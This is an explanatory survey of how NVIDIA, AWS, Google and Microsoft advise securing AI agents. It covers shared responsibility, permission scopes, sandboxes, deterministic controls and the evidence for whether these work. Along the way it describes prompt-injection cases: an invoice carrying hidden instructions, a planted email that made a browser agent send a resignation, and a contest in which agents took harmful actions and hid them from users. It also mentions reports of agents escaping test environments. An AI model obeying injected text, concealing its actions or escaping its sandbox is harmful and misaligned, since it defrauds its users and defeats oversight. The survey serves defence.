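# Cloud and platform vendors' safety frameworks for AI agents: what they share and whether they work

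## What are these frameworks, and what are they meant to prevent?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that lets the agent read data or change something, for example by looking up an order, sending an email or running a command. NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and other companies whose platforms businesses use to build agents publish material on how to make those agents safe and secure. Here, "vendor framework" means any of this material, whether it is written guidance, a scheme for classifying agents or software that a customer can run.

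### An assistant that pays invoices

A company might connect an agent to its accounts mailbox, order records and payment system. An employee then types, "Pay the invoices that match an order, and reorder anything we're short of." *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes the stages that a typical agent goes through, and this invoice assistant follows them closely.

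In the first stage, input, the agent collects the employee's request and the invoices, which people outside the company wrote. The application combines both with the system instructions (the developer's standing description of the agent's job and limits) and sends everything to the model as one prompt. The risk at this stage is that the model mistakes a line in an invoice for a request from the employee.

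The model then plans its steps, which might be to open each invoice, find the order, compare the amounts and pay. Planning is probabilistic, so the same invoice can lead to different plans, and the model can misread a legitimate document. Agents commonly plan in a loop, taking a step, looking at the result and planning again. Díaz and colleagues warn that every round is another chance for flawed logic or malicious data to affect the plan, and that the errors can compound.

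The model then makes a tool call, a request to pay with a payee, an amount and an account number, and ordinary software executes it. A mistake that was only text until this point now moves money, and how much depends on the permissions the company granted. An agent that can only draft payments for a person to release can do far less damage than one that can empty the account.

The last stage, the agent's report to the user, also carries risks. If the application displays the report carelessly, it may load an image from a web address that an attacker composed, which sends the attacker any company data included in the address. The report may also leave out what happened. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which, for most scenarios, participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and give the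 user no sign of it in its final message. Participants succeeded 8,648 times across all 41 scenarios.

Many agents also keep a memory between tasks, so a false claim in one invoice, such as that a supplier has changed banks, can affect a payment weeks later. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) quotes security executives who worry about procurement and finance for this reason, although one of them adds that most demonstrations so far have come from researchers rather than criminals.

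### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker talks to the agent, for instance by telling a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules. In an indirect injection, the text is in data that the agent reads, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. For the invoice assistant, indirect injection is the main worry, since anyone who can email the accounts department can try it.

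OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated testing found against its browser agent. The attack planted an email containing instructions in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

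Developers can't simply tell a model which text is data, as they can in some older software. Databases that use SQL, the standard language for querying them, would once run a command that a visitor typed into a web form. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's grammar, which a parser can use to tell code from data. Natural language has no equivalent, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C says that inside the model there is only ever a "next token", the next fragment of text to predict.

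Developers put markers around untrusted text and label it as coming from a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal activity and found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage is written, even when its label says otherwise.

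Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and argue that perfect prevention inside such a model is impossible. Their starting point is a standard result from statistics. Suppose a detector looks at the model's internal representation of some text and guesses whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

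$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}\right)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It runs from 0, when they have the same distribution, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. At 0 the detector might as well toss a coin, and at 1 it never errs. At 0.98 it gets one case in a hundred wrong, which is plenty for an attacker who can keep sending invoices.

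How much this proves depends on whether the representations overlap. They do at the model's input, where the word "pay" becomes the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume they also overlap deeper in the model, where each word's representation reflects its context. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption plausible for the models they examined, but an assumption doesn't justify the word "impossible". The argument also doesn't cover systems in which something outside the model decides which tool calls go through, a type of control that both AWS and Google recommend.

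Practitioners reach a similar view without relying on the theorem. OpenAI, which sells agents, writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same judgement from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities.

Solving it wouldn't make the invoice assistant safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can corrupt a tool call even when the agent ignores every outside instruction. If a forged invoice lists the thief's account number in the usual place, the agent pays the thief while doing what the employee asked, even though the invoice contains no hidden command.

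### Rogue actions, disclosure, and the missing attacker

Díaz and colleagues identify two main risks. Rogue actions are actions that are unintended, harmful, or against policy. Disclosure of sensitive data means the agent reveals private information to someone who shouldn't have it, for example by putting it in a web address the agent visits or in the notes attached to a code change. The two overlap, since an agent often leaks data by taking an action.

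An agent can take a rogue action without any attacker being involved. Díaz and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent picks the wrong Mike and sends him confidential material. They also mention agents that misunderstand a button on a complicated website and buy something by accident. The invoice assistant could pay the same bill twice because a supplier sent a reminder, or order ten pallets of paper when the employee wanted ten boxes.

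This is usually described as the difference between safety, which covers harmful or mistaken behaviour whatever its cause, and security, which covers attacks. The frameworks mix the two. Díaz and colleagues list the "wrong Mike" example under security risks. Microsoft, in its guidance on shared responsibility for AI, asks for a "safety system" that screens for both hateful content and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules.

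Mixing attacks with mistakes often does little harm when someone is designing a control. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a rule that blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. That rule stops both the ten pallets and the thief's invoice. But the distinction matters a great deal in judging the evidence. A filter that catches every injected instruction would not stop the duplicate payment, and a good score against attackers is very weak evidence of how often an agent misunderstands its own user.

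### Five kinds of publication

The vendors' material comes in five kinds, and they ask quite different things of a customer:

- Principles state what should hold for any agent and leave the means open. The paper by Díaz and colleagues is an example, with its demand that every agent have well-defined human controllers.
- Classification schemes sort agents by how much could go wrong, so that a customer knows how strict to be. AWS has an Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix, which runs from agents that need a person's approval before every action to agents that start work on their own when some outside event occurs.
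- Adoption guides go through the controls and explain how to set them up. Curry and Chuvakin (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, introduce one that takes Google's Secure AI Framework, a general scheme of 15 risks and matching controls, and shows how to implement it on Google's cloud.
- Runnable reference software is code that a customer can copy and adapt. AWS publishes a sample agent that works on code repositories and runs each task in its own isolated session, so that a mistake can damage only one branch of one repository.
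- Management products are services that a customer pays for. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the customer declares a model, tools and instructions, and AWS supplies the computing environment, the agent's identity, the networking and the monitoring.

These frameworks don't always separate principles from product descriptions. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* begins by stating principles, but its second half describes AgentCore, an AWS product.

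### Who is responsible for what

All this material is based on the shared responsibility model, an older arrangement from cloud computing. According to AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, with duties that vary by service.

Customers bear much of the responsibility for securing agents. In AgentCore's managed service, AWS isolates each session and patches the operating system. But anyone who gets past the login can reach every tool the customer has configured, so AWS leaves the customer to decide who may call the agent and to check its inputs. If a customer runs an agent with full administrative powers on its machine, AWS holds the customer responsible for whatever the agent does there. In the invoice case, the customer would therefore be responsible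 for dealing with the forged invoice, while AWS would be responsible for a flaw that let another company's agent into the session.

Microsoft divides responsibility according to what the customer buys. For a finished service, such as its Copilot assistants, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including the model, the plugins and the safety systems. When a customer builds its own application on Microsoft's AI platform, the two share responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration. In both cases, the customer is responsible for how people in its organisation use the AI.

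The division of responsibility between vendor and customer is less clear in practice. Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, examined a starter toolkit that AWS offered for deploying agents on AgentCore. By default, the toolkit created permissions that reached broadly across the customer's AWS account, whereas a careful administrator would have limited them to the resources the agent needed. Customers are ordinarily responsible for setting permissions, but here AWS's own tool set them, and a customer in a hurry would probably have kept the defaults.

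### Why vendors publish them

Vendors publish these frameworks partly because they run agents themselves and know things that their customers don't. Governments also ask for their input. AWS's four principles come from its reply to a request for information that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in January 2026. Vendors also need to reassure customers, because worried customers don't buy. Curry and Chuvakin say that security and privacy are executives' top concern when they choose an AI provider.

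The vendors also sell what they recommend. Curry and Chuvakin describe the controls in Google's framework as technology-agnostic, then advise readers to put an "AI firewall" in front of the model and name Google's own product, Model Armor. Microsoft recommends finished services like Copilot, both as a starting point and for all later AI work, because they leave the customer with the least to secure. That reason is true, but the advice also promotes Microsoft's own products.

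The vendors' commercial interest doesn't make their advice wrong. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, which sells no cloud services, gives the same central advice as AWS, which is to use fixed rules outside the model to limit what the system can do, because some attacks will get through. The commercial interest shows more in what vendors emphasize. Curry and Chuvakin call prompt injection "the new SQL injection", meaning that it is easy for attackers. That is fair, but David C wrote his piece to warn against the comparison because it suggests that a complete fix exists. He tells readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, a warning that vendors selling filters have less reason to stress.

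### What would count as evidence that they work

Claims that a framework works can rest on three levels of evidence, and vendors rarely make clear on their pages which level they mean.

The lowest level is that a control passes a test, in which somebody attacks an agent with and without the control and counts the successes. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and the success rate per attempt ran from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they aren't estimates of how often companies get attacked, as Dziemian and colleagues say, because contestants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. It also matters who does the testing. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the contest with government institutes in Britain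 and the United States, but the co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets.

A vendor's claim to have withstood thousands of attacks means little unless we know how many different attacks there were. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on researchers who retrained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools. The version trained on 7,132 attacks did worse against unfamiliar ones than the version trained on 4,282. At its worst, it fell for 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, since an attack tool that finds a working trick tends to reword it repeatedly. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the team chose them because they were known weak spots.

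One level up is showing that a control would have stopped a known incident. An analyst takes the record of the incident and works out at which step the control would have stopped it. This method deals with real attackers and real mistakes, but its weakness is hindsight. The $500 limit would have stopped a $40,000 payment to a forged account, but it would also have stopped most of the company's genuine bills, and someone in accounts would probably have raised the limit within a week. There are also few incidents to analyse for a threat like memory poisoning, which researchers have mostly shown in demonstrations.

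The highest level is outcome evidence, which shows that organisations that adopt a framework suffer fewer incidents, or smaller losses, than similar organisations that don't. SQL injection shows roughly what success looks like over time. David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010 and that, after a decade of breaches and better defaults, the flaw is now rare in websites. He gives no figures, and much else changed as better defaults spread, but how common the attacks and the flaw are is the right thing to measure. The comparison is hard to make for agents. Companies that adopt a framework are probably more careful to begin with, which would make the framework look better than it is. They probably also keep better logs and so notice more of their own incidents, which would make it look worse.

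## What do NVIDIA, AWS, Google and Microsoft tell customers to do?

These four vendors ask customers to do very different work, so comparing companies that follow a framework with companies that don't requires knowing what following it involves. A company following NVIDIA's 2025 recipe would retrain a language model, while one following Microsoft's guidance would mostly draw up inventories, name owners and set permissions, and might never change a model. The advice also changes quickly. NVIDIA stopped maintaining its recipe eleven months after creating it, and its newer software is based on a nearly opposite idea of where an agent's safety should come from.

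### NVIDIA's recipe for a safer model

NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI* (2025) is a sample project for customers to copy and adapt, which the company calls a blueprint. It consists mainly of notebooks, which mix explanation with code the reader can run. NVIDIA created the project's code repository in May 2025. It lists developers, safety researchers, product managers and compliance teams as the audience. Product managers and compliance teams would need help, since hosting the model takes eight of NVIDIA's H100 or A100 chips.

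NVIDIA's recipe is for companies that build agents on open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and modify. In its post introducing the recipe, NVIDIA warns that such models don't always match a company's own safety policies. The recipe is meant to address this in three stages: build, deploy and run.

Most of the work is in the build stage, where the company first tests its existing model. For content safety, it gives the model prompts from two test collections, one of them NVIDIA's own, and a second model checks whether the answers are harmful. For security, a scanner called garak tries known kinds of attack, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections, and measures how well the model resists them. The company compares the results with thresholds it sets itself. It also measures how well the model does ordinary tasks, because safety training can make it worse at them.

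The company then retrains the model on a blend of four datasets. The notebooks use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from prompts paired with good responses. NVIDIA has the model itself, or a closely related one, write those responses, which presumably helps preserve the model's other abilities because it is learning from text much like its own. The company then repeats the measurements, and if the new scores meet its thresholds, it can treat the model as "trusted" and deploy it. On NVIDIA's own tests, retraining raised the content-safety score by six percentage points and the security score by seven, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

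To deploy the model, the company packages it as a NIM, NVIDIA's format for a ready-to-run model service. At the run stage, software called NeMo Guardrails adds filters, which are models or rules that scan text entering or leaving an agent. One filter looks for toxic or biased content, another keeps the conversation on approved subjects, and a third looks for jailbreaks. The filters are there because, according to NVIDIA, some risk always remains after retraining, yet its quickstart instructions make adding them optional.

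Little of the recipe concerns tools, although its title includes the word "agentic". A retrained model might be less likely to obey a hidden instruction in an invoice. But no step in the recipe limits which payments the invoice assistant can make, so a mistake by the "trusted" model costs as much as the same mistake by the original one.

NVIDIA stopped maintaining its *Safety for Agentic AI* blueprint on 22 April 2026. In its notice, it recommends three of its other products: NeMo Guardrails; NeMo Auditor, which scans for vulnerabilities before deployment; and Safe Synthesizer, which generates training data. In late November the blueprint's catalogue entry still carried a banner marking it as deprecated and advising users to move to "another model", which looks like stock wording, since the blueprint isn't a model. Neither the notice nor the banner includes a reason.

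The most likely explanation is that NVIDIA would rather support products than sample notebooks. The three replacements cover scanning, filtering and some of the data preparation. NeMo Guardrails has also grown beyond the recipe's three filters, and NVIDIA now lists checks for personal data and for whether an answer is grounded in the retrieved documents. But the notice lists no replacement for the retraining, the most distinctive part of the recipe. That isn't evidence that retraining failed, and there is no suggestion in either notice that it did. A company that still wants to retrain a model this way has to work from code that NVIDIA no longer maintains.

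### OpenShell and the move outside the model

According to AI News (2026), NVIDIA announced OpenShell on 16 March 2026, five weeks before that notice. OpenShell is an open-source runtime, the software in which an agent runs. The notice doesn't mention OpenShell, which deals with a different part of the problem and isn't a replacement for the recipe.

In its launch post, NVIDIA argues that a long-running agent needs to be safe, capable and autonomous, and that existing methods reliably deliver only two of the three. Without access to the payment system, for example, the invoice assistant is safe and can run alone, but it can't pay anything. If it has access and asks about every payment, somebody has to be there to answer. If it has access and doesn't ask, nothing but the assistant itself restrains it. NVIDIA considers this last arrangement the critical failure, because the protections run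 inside the process they are supposed to protect against.

OpenShell therefore runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, and software outside the agent checks each action before it happens. The sandbox denies everything that a rule doesn't permit. Existing agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run in it without code changes. An agent that is blocked can propose a new rule, and a person decides whether to accept it. OpenShell also has a privacy router, which sends sensitive material to a model on the company's own machines and uses outside models only when the company's policy allows.

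This eases NVIDIA's three-way trade-off but doesn't remove it. A person no longer has to approve each payment, but someone still has to write the rules and decide on the agent's requests to change them. If the rules are too strict, those requests will pile up, and the person will again spend much of their time answering the agent.

Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that on 28 September NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which includes OpenShell. NVIDIA said the work was partly a response to reports of agents escaping test environments and entering systems without permission. The platform has three layers. The application layer holds the model, its tools and its data. OpenShell belongs to the runtime layer, where the agent executes. The infrastructure layer is the hardware and the network, and there NVIDIA adds Sentry, a watchdog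 that runs on a separate chip, the BlueField-4 data processing unit. In one of NVIDIA's designs, traffic between the agent and its model passes through that chip, so Sentry could cut off the agent even if it broke out of its sandbox.

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes Sentry as an optional reference design. Sentry requires supported NVIDIA hardware, whereas OpenShell has a permissive open-source licence and can be extended to other makers' chips. "Using NVIDIA's platform" can therefore mean anything from downloading free software to buying racks of equipment, which matters when counting its adopters. NVIDIA says that more than 100 organisations are working with the technologies, but that figure includes companies at very different stages.

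On 21 October NVIDIA published the current version of its advice, the OpenShell Reference Architecture. NVIDIA (2026) puts the premise in one sentence: "An agent cannot govern itself." OpenShell now has four main components:

- The gateway is the control plane, a central service that creates and removes sandboxes and manages their policies.
- The supervisor checks the agent's outbound requests against policy and controls its access to passwords and keys. It runs completely separately from the sandbox.
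- The sandbox isolates the agent and restricts the files and processes it can use.
- The policy prover checks by formal verification, which is a kind of mathematical proof, that a policy grants no more than a ceiling set by the organisation.

The last of these is the least familiar. Suppose a company sets a ceiling that lets its invoice assistant read supplier records but never change them. A tired administrator later approves a new policy that includes permission to edit them, perhaps because the agent asked for it in a long request. The prover compares the policy with the ceiling and finds the excess permission before the agent can use it. This catches only permissions that exceed the ceiling, so someone has to choose the right limits in advance.

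NVIDIA isn't a cloud provider in the way the other three vendors are, and its architecture can run on their services. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports that the architecture supports cloud operating systems from AWS, Google and Microsoft, as well as Windows, and that the banks BBVA and Santander are exploring it. It also quotes Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, saying that agents can "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField", all three of which are NVIDIA hardware.

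OpenShell is still new software, and was at version 0.1.0 when the platform launched. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in a directory of security tools, dates version 0.1.7 to 3 November. It says the previous version, released a week earlier, stopped the gateway from starting unless the customer had set up authentication. If the entry is right, customers could until then run the gateway, which controls all their sandboxes, without requiring anyone to log in.

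### AWS's four scopes

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* helps customers work out how much containment a particular agent needs, a step before NVIDIA's platform, which starts with how to contain it. AWS based the matrix on an earlier one for generative AI and calls it a "mental model", so there is nothing to install. A customer places an agent in one of four scopes, then goes through six areas of security to see what that scope requires. AWS illustrates the scopes with an agent that helps to arrange a meeting.

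| Scope | What the agent may do | The meeting example | Where security effort goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | A person starts it. It reads and recommends but changes nothing. | It searches calendars and suggests times, and can't book. | Keeping it read-only, checking its inputs |
| 2. Prescribed agency | A person starts it. It prepares changes, and a person approves each one. | It proposes a time and waits for approval before sending invitations. | A sound approval process |
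| 3. Supervised agency | A person starts it. It then acts within set limits without asking again. | It picks a time and sends the invitations. | Continuous monitoring, an off switch |
| 4. Full agency | It starts itself when something happens, with little oversight. | It sees in the meeting notes that people agreed to meet next week, checks their calendars and sends the invitations. | Detecting unusual behaviour, automatic containment |

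The example works well because the rows differ mainly in who decides, while the task hardly changes. The invoice assistant from the opening example is in Scope 3, since an employee asks it to pay matching invoices and it does so. The company could move it to Scope 2 by having a person release each payment. Letting the assistant start whenever a new invoice arrives would move it to Scope 4, and anyone able to email the accounts department could then trigger it.

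The scopes combine two questions, whether a person starts the agent and whether a person approves its changes. Some agents don't fit, such as one that starts by itself, drafts a payment and then waits for approval. It is too independent for Scope 2 and too closely supervised for Scope 4. The scopes also don't depend on what is at stake, so a meeting scheduler and an agent that moves large sums can both be in Scope 3. A customer who used the scope alone to decide how strict to be would be equally strict with both.

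Identity, one of the six areas, covers who the agent is acting for. An ordinary login and a read-only account are enough at the lower scopes, but at the higher ones AWS wants credentials issued only when needed and repeated checks during long sessions. AWS particularly wants to avoid the "confused deputy", an agent that does something for a person that the person isn't entitled to do. For example, a junior clerk who can't open the payroll records might ask an agent that can.

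The second area is memory, where AWS wants customers to check and encrypt what an agent stores because poisoned memories can persist between sessions. The third is logging, which ranges from a plain record of steps at the low scopes to tamper-evident records of what the agent did and why at the high scopes. The fourth covers filters, sandboxes, limits on computing resources, and circuit breakers that halt a runaway process.

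The remaining two areas are the agent's operating limits and its dealings with other systems. AWS says that agents at low scopes should have fixed limits, while those at higher scopes may use "self-adjusting boundaries" that respond to context. It adds that even a Scope 4 agent must never leave the bounds of its designed purpose. That's hard to apply as written, because a self-adjusting limit needs another limit on how far it can adjust. In dealings with other systems, if an agent updates the order records but fails to make the payment, the customer needs a way to undo the update.

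### AWS's four principles

AWS is firmer about this in the four principles it drew from its 2026 reply to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two of them apply existing practice to agents. Customers should use secure development methods for every component, including the model and its prompts. They should also keep all the ordinary security controls, most importantly least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs.

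The first of those requires more than ordinary software testing. A developer can test ordinary software by confirming that the same input still gives the same output, but a model's output varies. AWS therefore wants customers to add tests of the agent's behaviour, including simulated attacks, and to repeat them whenever something changes, such as a model update, a reworded prompt or a new tool. A company whose supplier updates the model every few months would have to retest its invoice assistant each time, even if the company itself had changed nothing.

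The third principle, which AWS calls the most important architectural one, is that security should start with deterministic controls outside the agent. A deterministic control is a fixed rule that ordinary software enforces, so the same input always gives the same decision. AWS describes these rules as a "security box" around the agent that checks everything passing between the agent and the outside world. Telling the model to stay within its limits isn't a deterministic control, because a prompt injection can override the instruction.

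The matrix allows boundaries that adjust themselves at the higher scopes, while the principles call for fixed boundaries at the start. AWS partly reconciles the two by expecting the boundaries to change over time, and it suggests that specialised agents overseeing other agents might replace some of the fixed rules. The principles give the clearer answer for a customer deciding what to build now. AWS says some fixed limits will probably stay for the foreseeable future because certain outcomes are unacceptable however well an agent has behaved.

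The fourth principle is that a company should give an agent more autonomy only as its record justifies it. At first a person decides on every high-consequence action, such as a payment or a change to valuable data. The company records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the record is good, the company can move from approving actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, and eventually let the agent act alone. It does this for one type of operation at a time, because a good record at matching invoices to orders isn't evidence that the agent can reorder stock. The company should also be ready to require approval again.

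AWS doesn't say how long a good record has to be. A little arithmetic helps here. Suppose the agent gets a fraction $p$ of invoices wrong, and that its errors are independent of each other. The chance of $n$ correct invoices in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect record still fails to rule out with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

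Even after an agent has handled 300 invoices correctly, its true error rate could still be about 1%. For a company that pays 1,000 invoices a month, that would mean ten wrong payments. This estimate also assumes that future invoices resemble past ones. If someone starts forging invoices, a perfect record on honest ones is almost no evidence of how the agent will handle the forgeries.

The record can also mislead if reviewers approve actions by reflex, which AWS warns happens when they have too many to approve. The log will then show near-perfect agreement between the agent and its reviewer, whether or not the agent was right. The third item in the record, the final outcome, is therefore the one to judge the agent by. For an invoice, that outcome may take weeks to learn, when a supplier asks about a missing payment.

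AWS sells an implementation of all this in AgentCore. Its gateway checks tool calls, down to individual parameters such as the amount of a payment, against rules that customers write in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. Teams can also draft the rules in plain English, which a model converts into Cedar for a person to review. This is a sensible convenience, but it means a language model helps write the rules that constrain language models, so the person has to review them carefully. AWS offers its filters, Bedrock Guardrails, as an addition to these controls.

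### Google's three principles and two layers

Google's paper came out in May 2025, before NIST asked AWS for its views, and much of it resembles what AWS later wrote. Díaz and colleagues present it as an introduction to a longer technical paper. They wrote it mainly for people who develop agent products and included boxes of questions for these developers to work through at each stage. Google's paper sets out three principles, each leading to a type of control.

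The first is that every agent must have well-defined human controllers. The system must get a person's approval before it does anything critical or irreversible, like deleting a large amount of data. It also has to distinguish authorized users' instructions from everything else the agent reads. Since models can't do this reliably, the surrounding software has to help by giving users a secure channel for their commands and each agent its own identity. If a whole department shares the invoice assistant, one employee's request shouldn't trigger an action that affects a colleague's suppliers.

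The second principle limits the agent's powers and goes beyond ordinary least privilege, under which a company normally gives software only the permissions its job requires and leaves them in place. Díaz and colleagues want an agent's permissions to change with the task, so that an agent can't delete files while it is helping with creative writing, even if it can at other times. If an employee asked the invoice assistant to list unpaid bills, it would have no access to the payment system until somebody asked it to pay one. Users should be able to see and revoke the powers they have delegated, and the agent must never be able to extend its own.

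The paper doesn't specify what decides which permissions each request needs. If a model decides, text that fools it might also get it to grant more permissions. If fixed rules decide, someone has to foresee the tasks, which is manageable for an agent with one narrow job but harder for a general office assistant.

Observability is the third principle. The system should log what the agent received, which tools it called and with what parameters, what it produced and, ideally, its intermediate reasoning. Developers should also label each action as either only reading data or changing something, because a rule such as "ask before anything irreversible" can't work unless the software can identify which actions are irreversible.

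Google enforces the principles with two layers of defence. The first is a policy engine, which checks each proposed tool call against rules, such as the $500 purchase limit, and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. Rules can also take account of what the agent did earlier. Díaz and colleagues describe one that stops an agent from emailing outsiders if it has just processed data from a source known to be suspicious, unless the user approves. They acknowledge that when an agent reads a document and then sends an email, a simple rule cannot distinguish a task the user requested from theft.

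The second layer uses AI to judge what fixed rules can't. Developers train the main model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Smaller "guard models" check inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. Another model can examine the agent's plan and estimate whether it will lead to an undesirable result. These defences handle context better than rules do, but Díaz and colleagues say that new attacks can still get past them, and that they aren't enough on their own for critical or irreversible actions. The second layer should make bad plans rarer, and the first should limit the damage when one gets through. If the second layer flags a plan as risky, that can also trigger stricter rules in the first.

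Google supports both layers with continual testing. Its teams rerun old attacks to check that fixes still hold, and try variations on known ones. They also simulate attacks to find weaknesses (red teaming), and outside researchers report flaws through a Google programme.

### What the Secure AI Framework 2.0 added

Google then added these ideas to its Secure AI Framework, a wider scheme of AI risks and controls. In *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, Curry and Beanish explain that version 2.0 adds guidance on agent risks and controls. Their guide covers 24 controls, including three specifically for agents: permissions, user control and observability. These have almost the same names as the controls that Díaz and colleagues attached to their three principles in the 2025 paper, and are similar in substance. They are now in a catalogue with controls for training data,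 infrastructure and incident response, so a company that works through the catalogue will come to them. Google has also contributed parts of the framework to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

The guide is for businesses that use Google's models, or train their own, on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications. It covers agents that customers build there, but not Google's consumer Gemini apps or Gemini Enterprise. For each control, Curry and Beanish describe what Google already does and then what the customer should consider doing. This makes the guide easier to act on than the principles, because readers can see which settings are left for them to change.

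Logging shows why this is useful. By default, Vertex AI doesn't log users' prompts or the model's responses, apart from some abuse monitoring that customers can also configure. Model Armor, Google's filter, doesn't log them by default either. Curry and Beanish discuss this under the handling of user data, where the default makes sense because storing customers' messages is a risk. But under the observability principle, a company should have a record of what an agent received and produced. A company that keeps the defaults will lack part of that record, and it may not find out until it tries to work out why its agent paid a forged invoice.

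Some of the guide's product names are out of date. By May 2026 Google had renamed Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, a name that is easy to confuse with Gemini Enterprise, a product the guide excludes.

### Microsoft's guidance for the whole organisation

Google's paper is about how to build one agent well, while Microsoft's guidance starts with an organisation that has a great many agents and may not know about all of them. The guidance is part of the Cloud Adoption Framework, a general guide to moving an organisation onto Microsoft's cloud, and covers four phases: planning, governing and securing, building, and managing. Most of the safety material is in the second phase, in *Governance and security for AI agents across the organization*, which is written for organisational leaders and cloud governance teams.

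Microsoft says those leaders need to know which agents the organisation has and who is responsible for each. They also need to control what each agent can access, watch its behaviour and step in when it does something it shouldn't. Microsoft's approach is to manage every agent, whoever built it, through a single control plane. It recommends giving the job to the people who already govern the organisation's cloud, to avoid creating a separate bureaucracy for agents.

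The first tool customers need is a registry that lists every agent with its owner, purpose, platform and access. Microsoft reasons that nobody can govern an agent they don't know about. A small organisation can start with a manual list, while a larger one can use the registry in Microsoft's Agent 365 or, failing that, its identity service, Entra.

Each agent also needs its own identity, a separate account that lets the organisation set the agent's permissions and trace its actions. If five agents shared the finance department's login, the log wouldn't show which one had paid a forged invoice, and cutting off that login would stop all five. The organisation also needs to delete each account when it retires the agent.

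Microsoft then sets ten baseline security requirements. Three apply mostly before an agent goes live. The organisation must train its security and development staff in AI-specific attacks, hold the agent's infrastructure to the same standards as its customer-facing systems, and attack the agent to find weaknesses. It must repeat these attacks after any significant update.

Five more apply to the running agent. The organisation turns on a service that detects AI-specific threats and filters what goes into and out of the agent, treating all incoming text, files and images as potentially hostile. It uses managed identities, with which the cloud platform handles the agent's credentials, so developers don't hold passwords they could lose. It enforces least privilege for every tool and restricts outside connections to trusted servers and approved partners. The final two are for when something goes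 wrong. Alerts about agents go to the same security centre as other alerts, and the organisation has a plan for disabling an agent quickly while preserving its logs. Microsoft suggests practising the plan for agents that support critical operations.

Every agent must meet all ten requirements. This gives the organisation a minimum standard, which AWS's matrix doesn't set as plainly, but it also holds an agent that answers questions about the lunch menu to the same standard as one that pays invoices. A team with a harmless agent might well be tempted to leave it off the registry.

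The guidance also covers data. An agent working for an employee should inherit that employee's permissions, so that a helpdesk agent shows people only their own personnel record. Public-facing agents must not have access to internal data. The guidance also addresses how long to keep logs and memories, which country to store data in, and how much each department's agents cost to run. Costs matter for safety because they can reveal an agent stuck in a loop, and Microsoft recommends real-time alerts when spending nears a limit.

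Microsoft advises companies to start by monitoring the environments in which teams build agents and to add restrictions gradually, so that strict rules don't stifle development. This is reasonable advice for a company that doesn't yet know what its agents do, but during the first phase the company may not learn about a bad action until it appears in the logs. The ten requirements, including least privilege, still apply to the agents themselves, and they matter much more than monitoring for any agent that handles money.

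### Agent 365

Microsoft's control plane for agents, Agent 365, became generally available on 1 May 2026. It mostly extends existing products to cover agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, Entra handles identities and access, Purview controls what data agents can use and share, and Defender detects threats and blocks malicious tool calls. Security staff keep working in the tools they know, and an overview page brings the information together. Companies that already use these products have an obvious reason to choose Agent 365, but others would have to adopt several Microsoft products at once.

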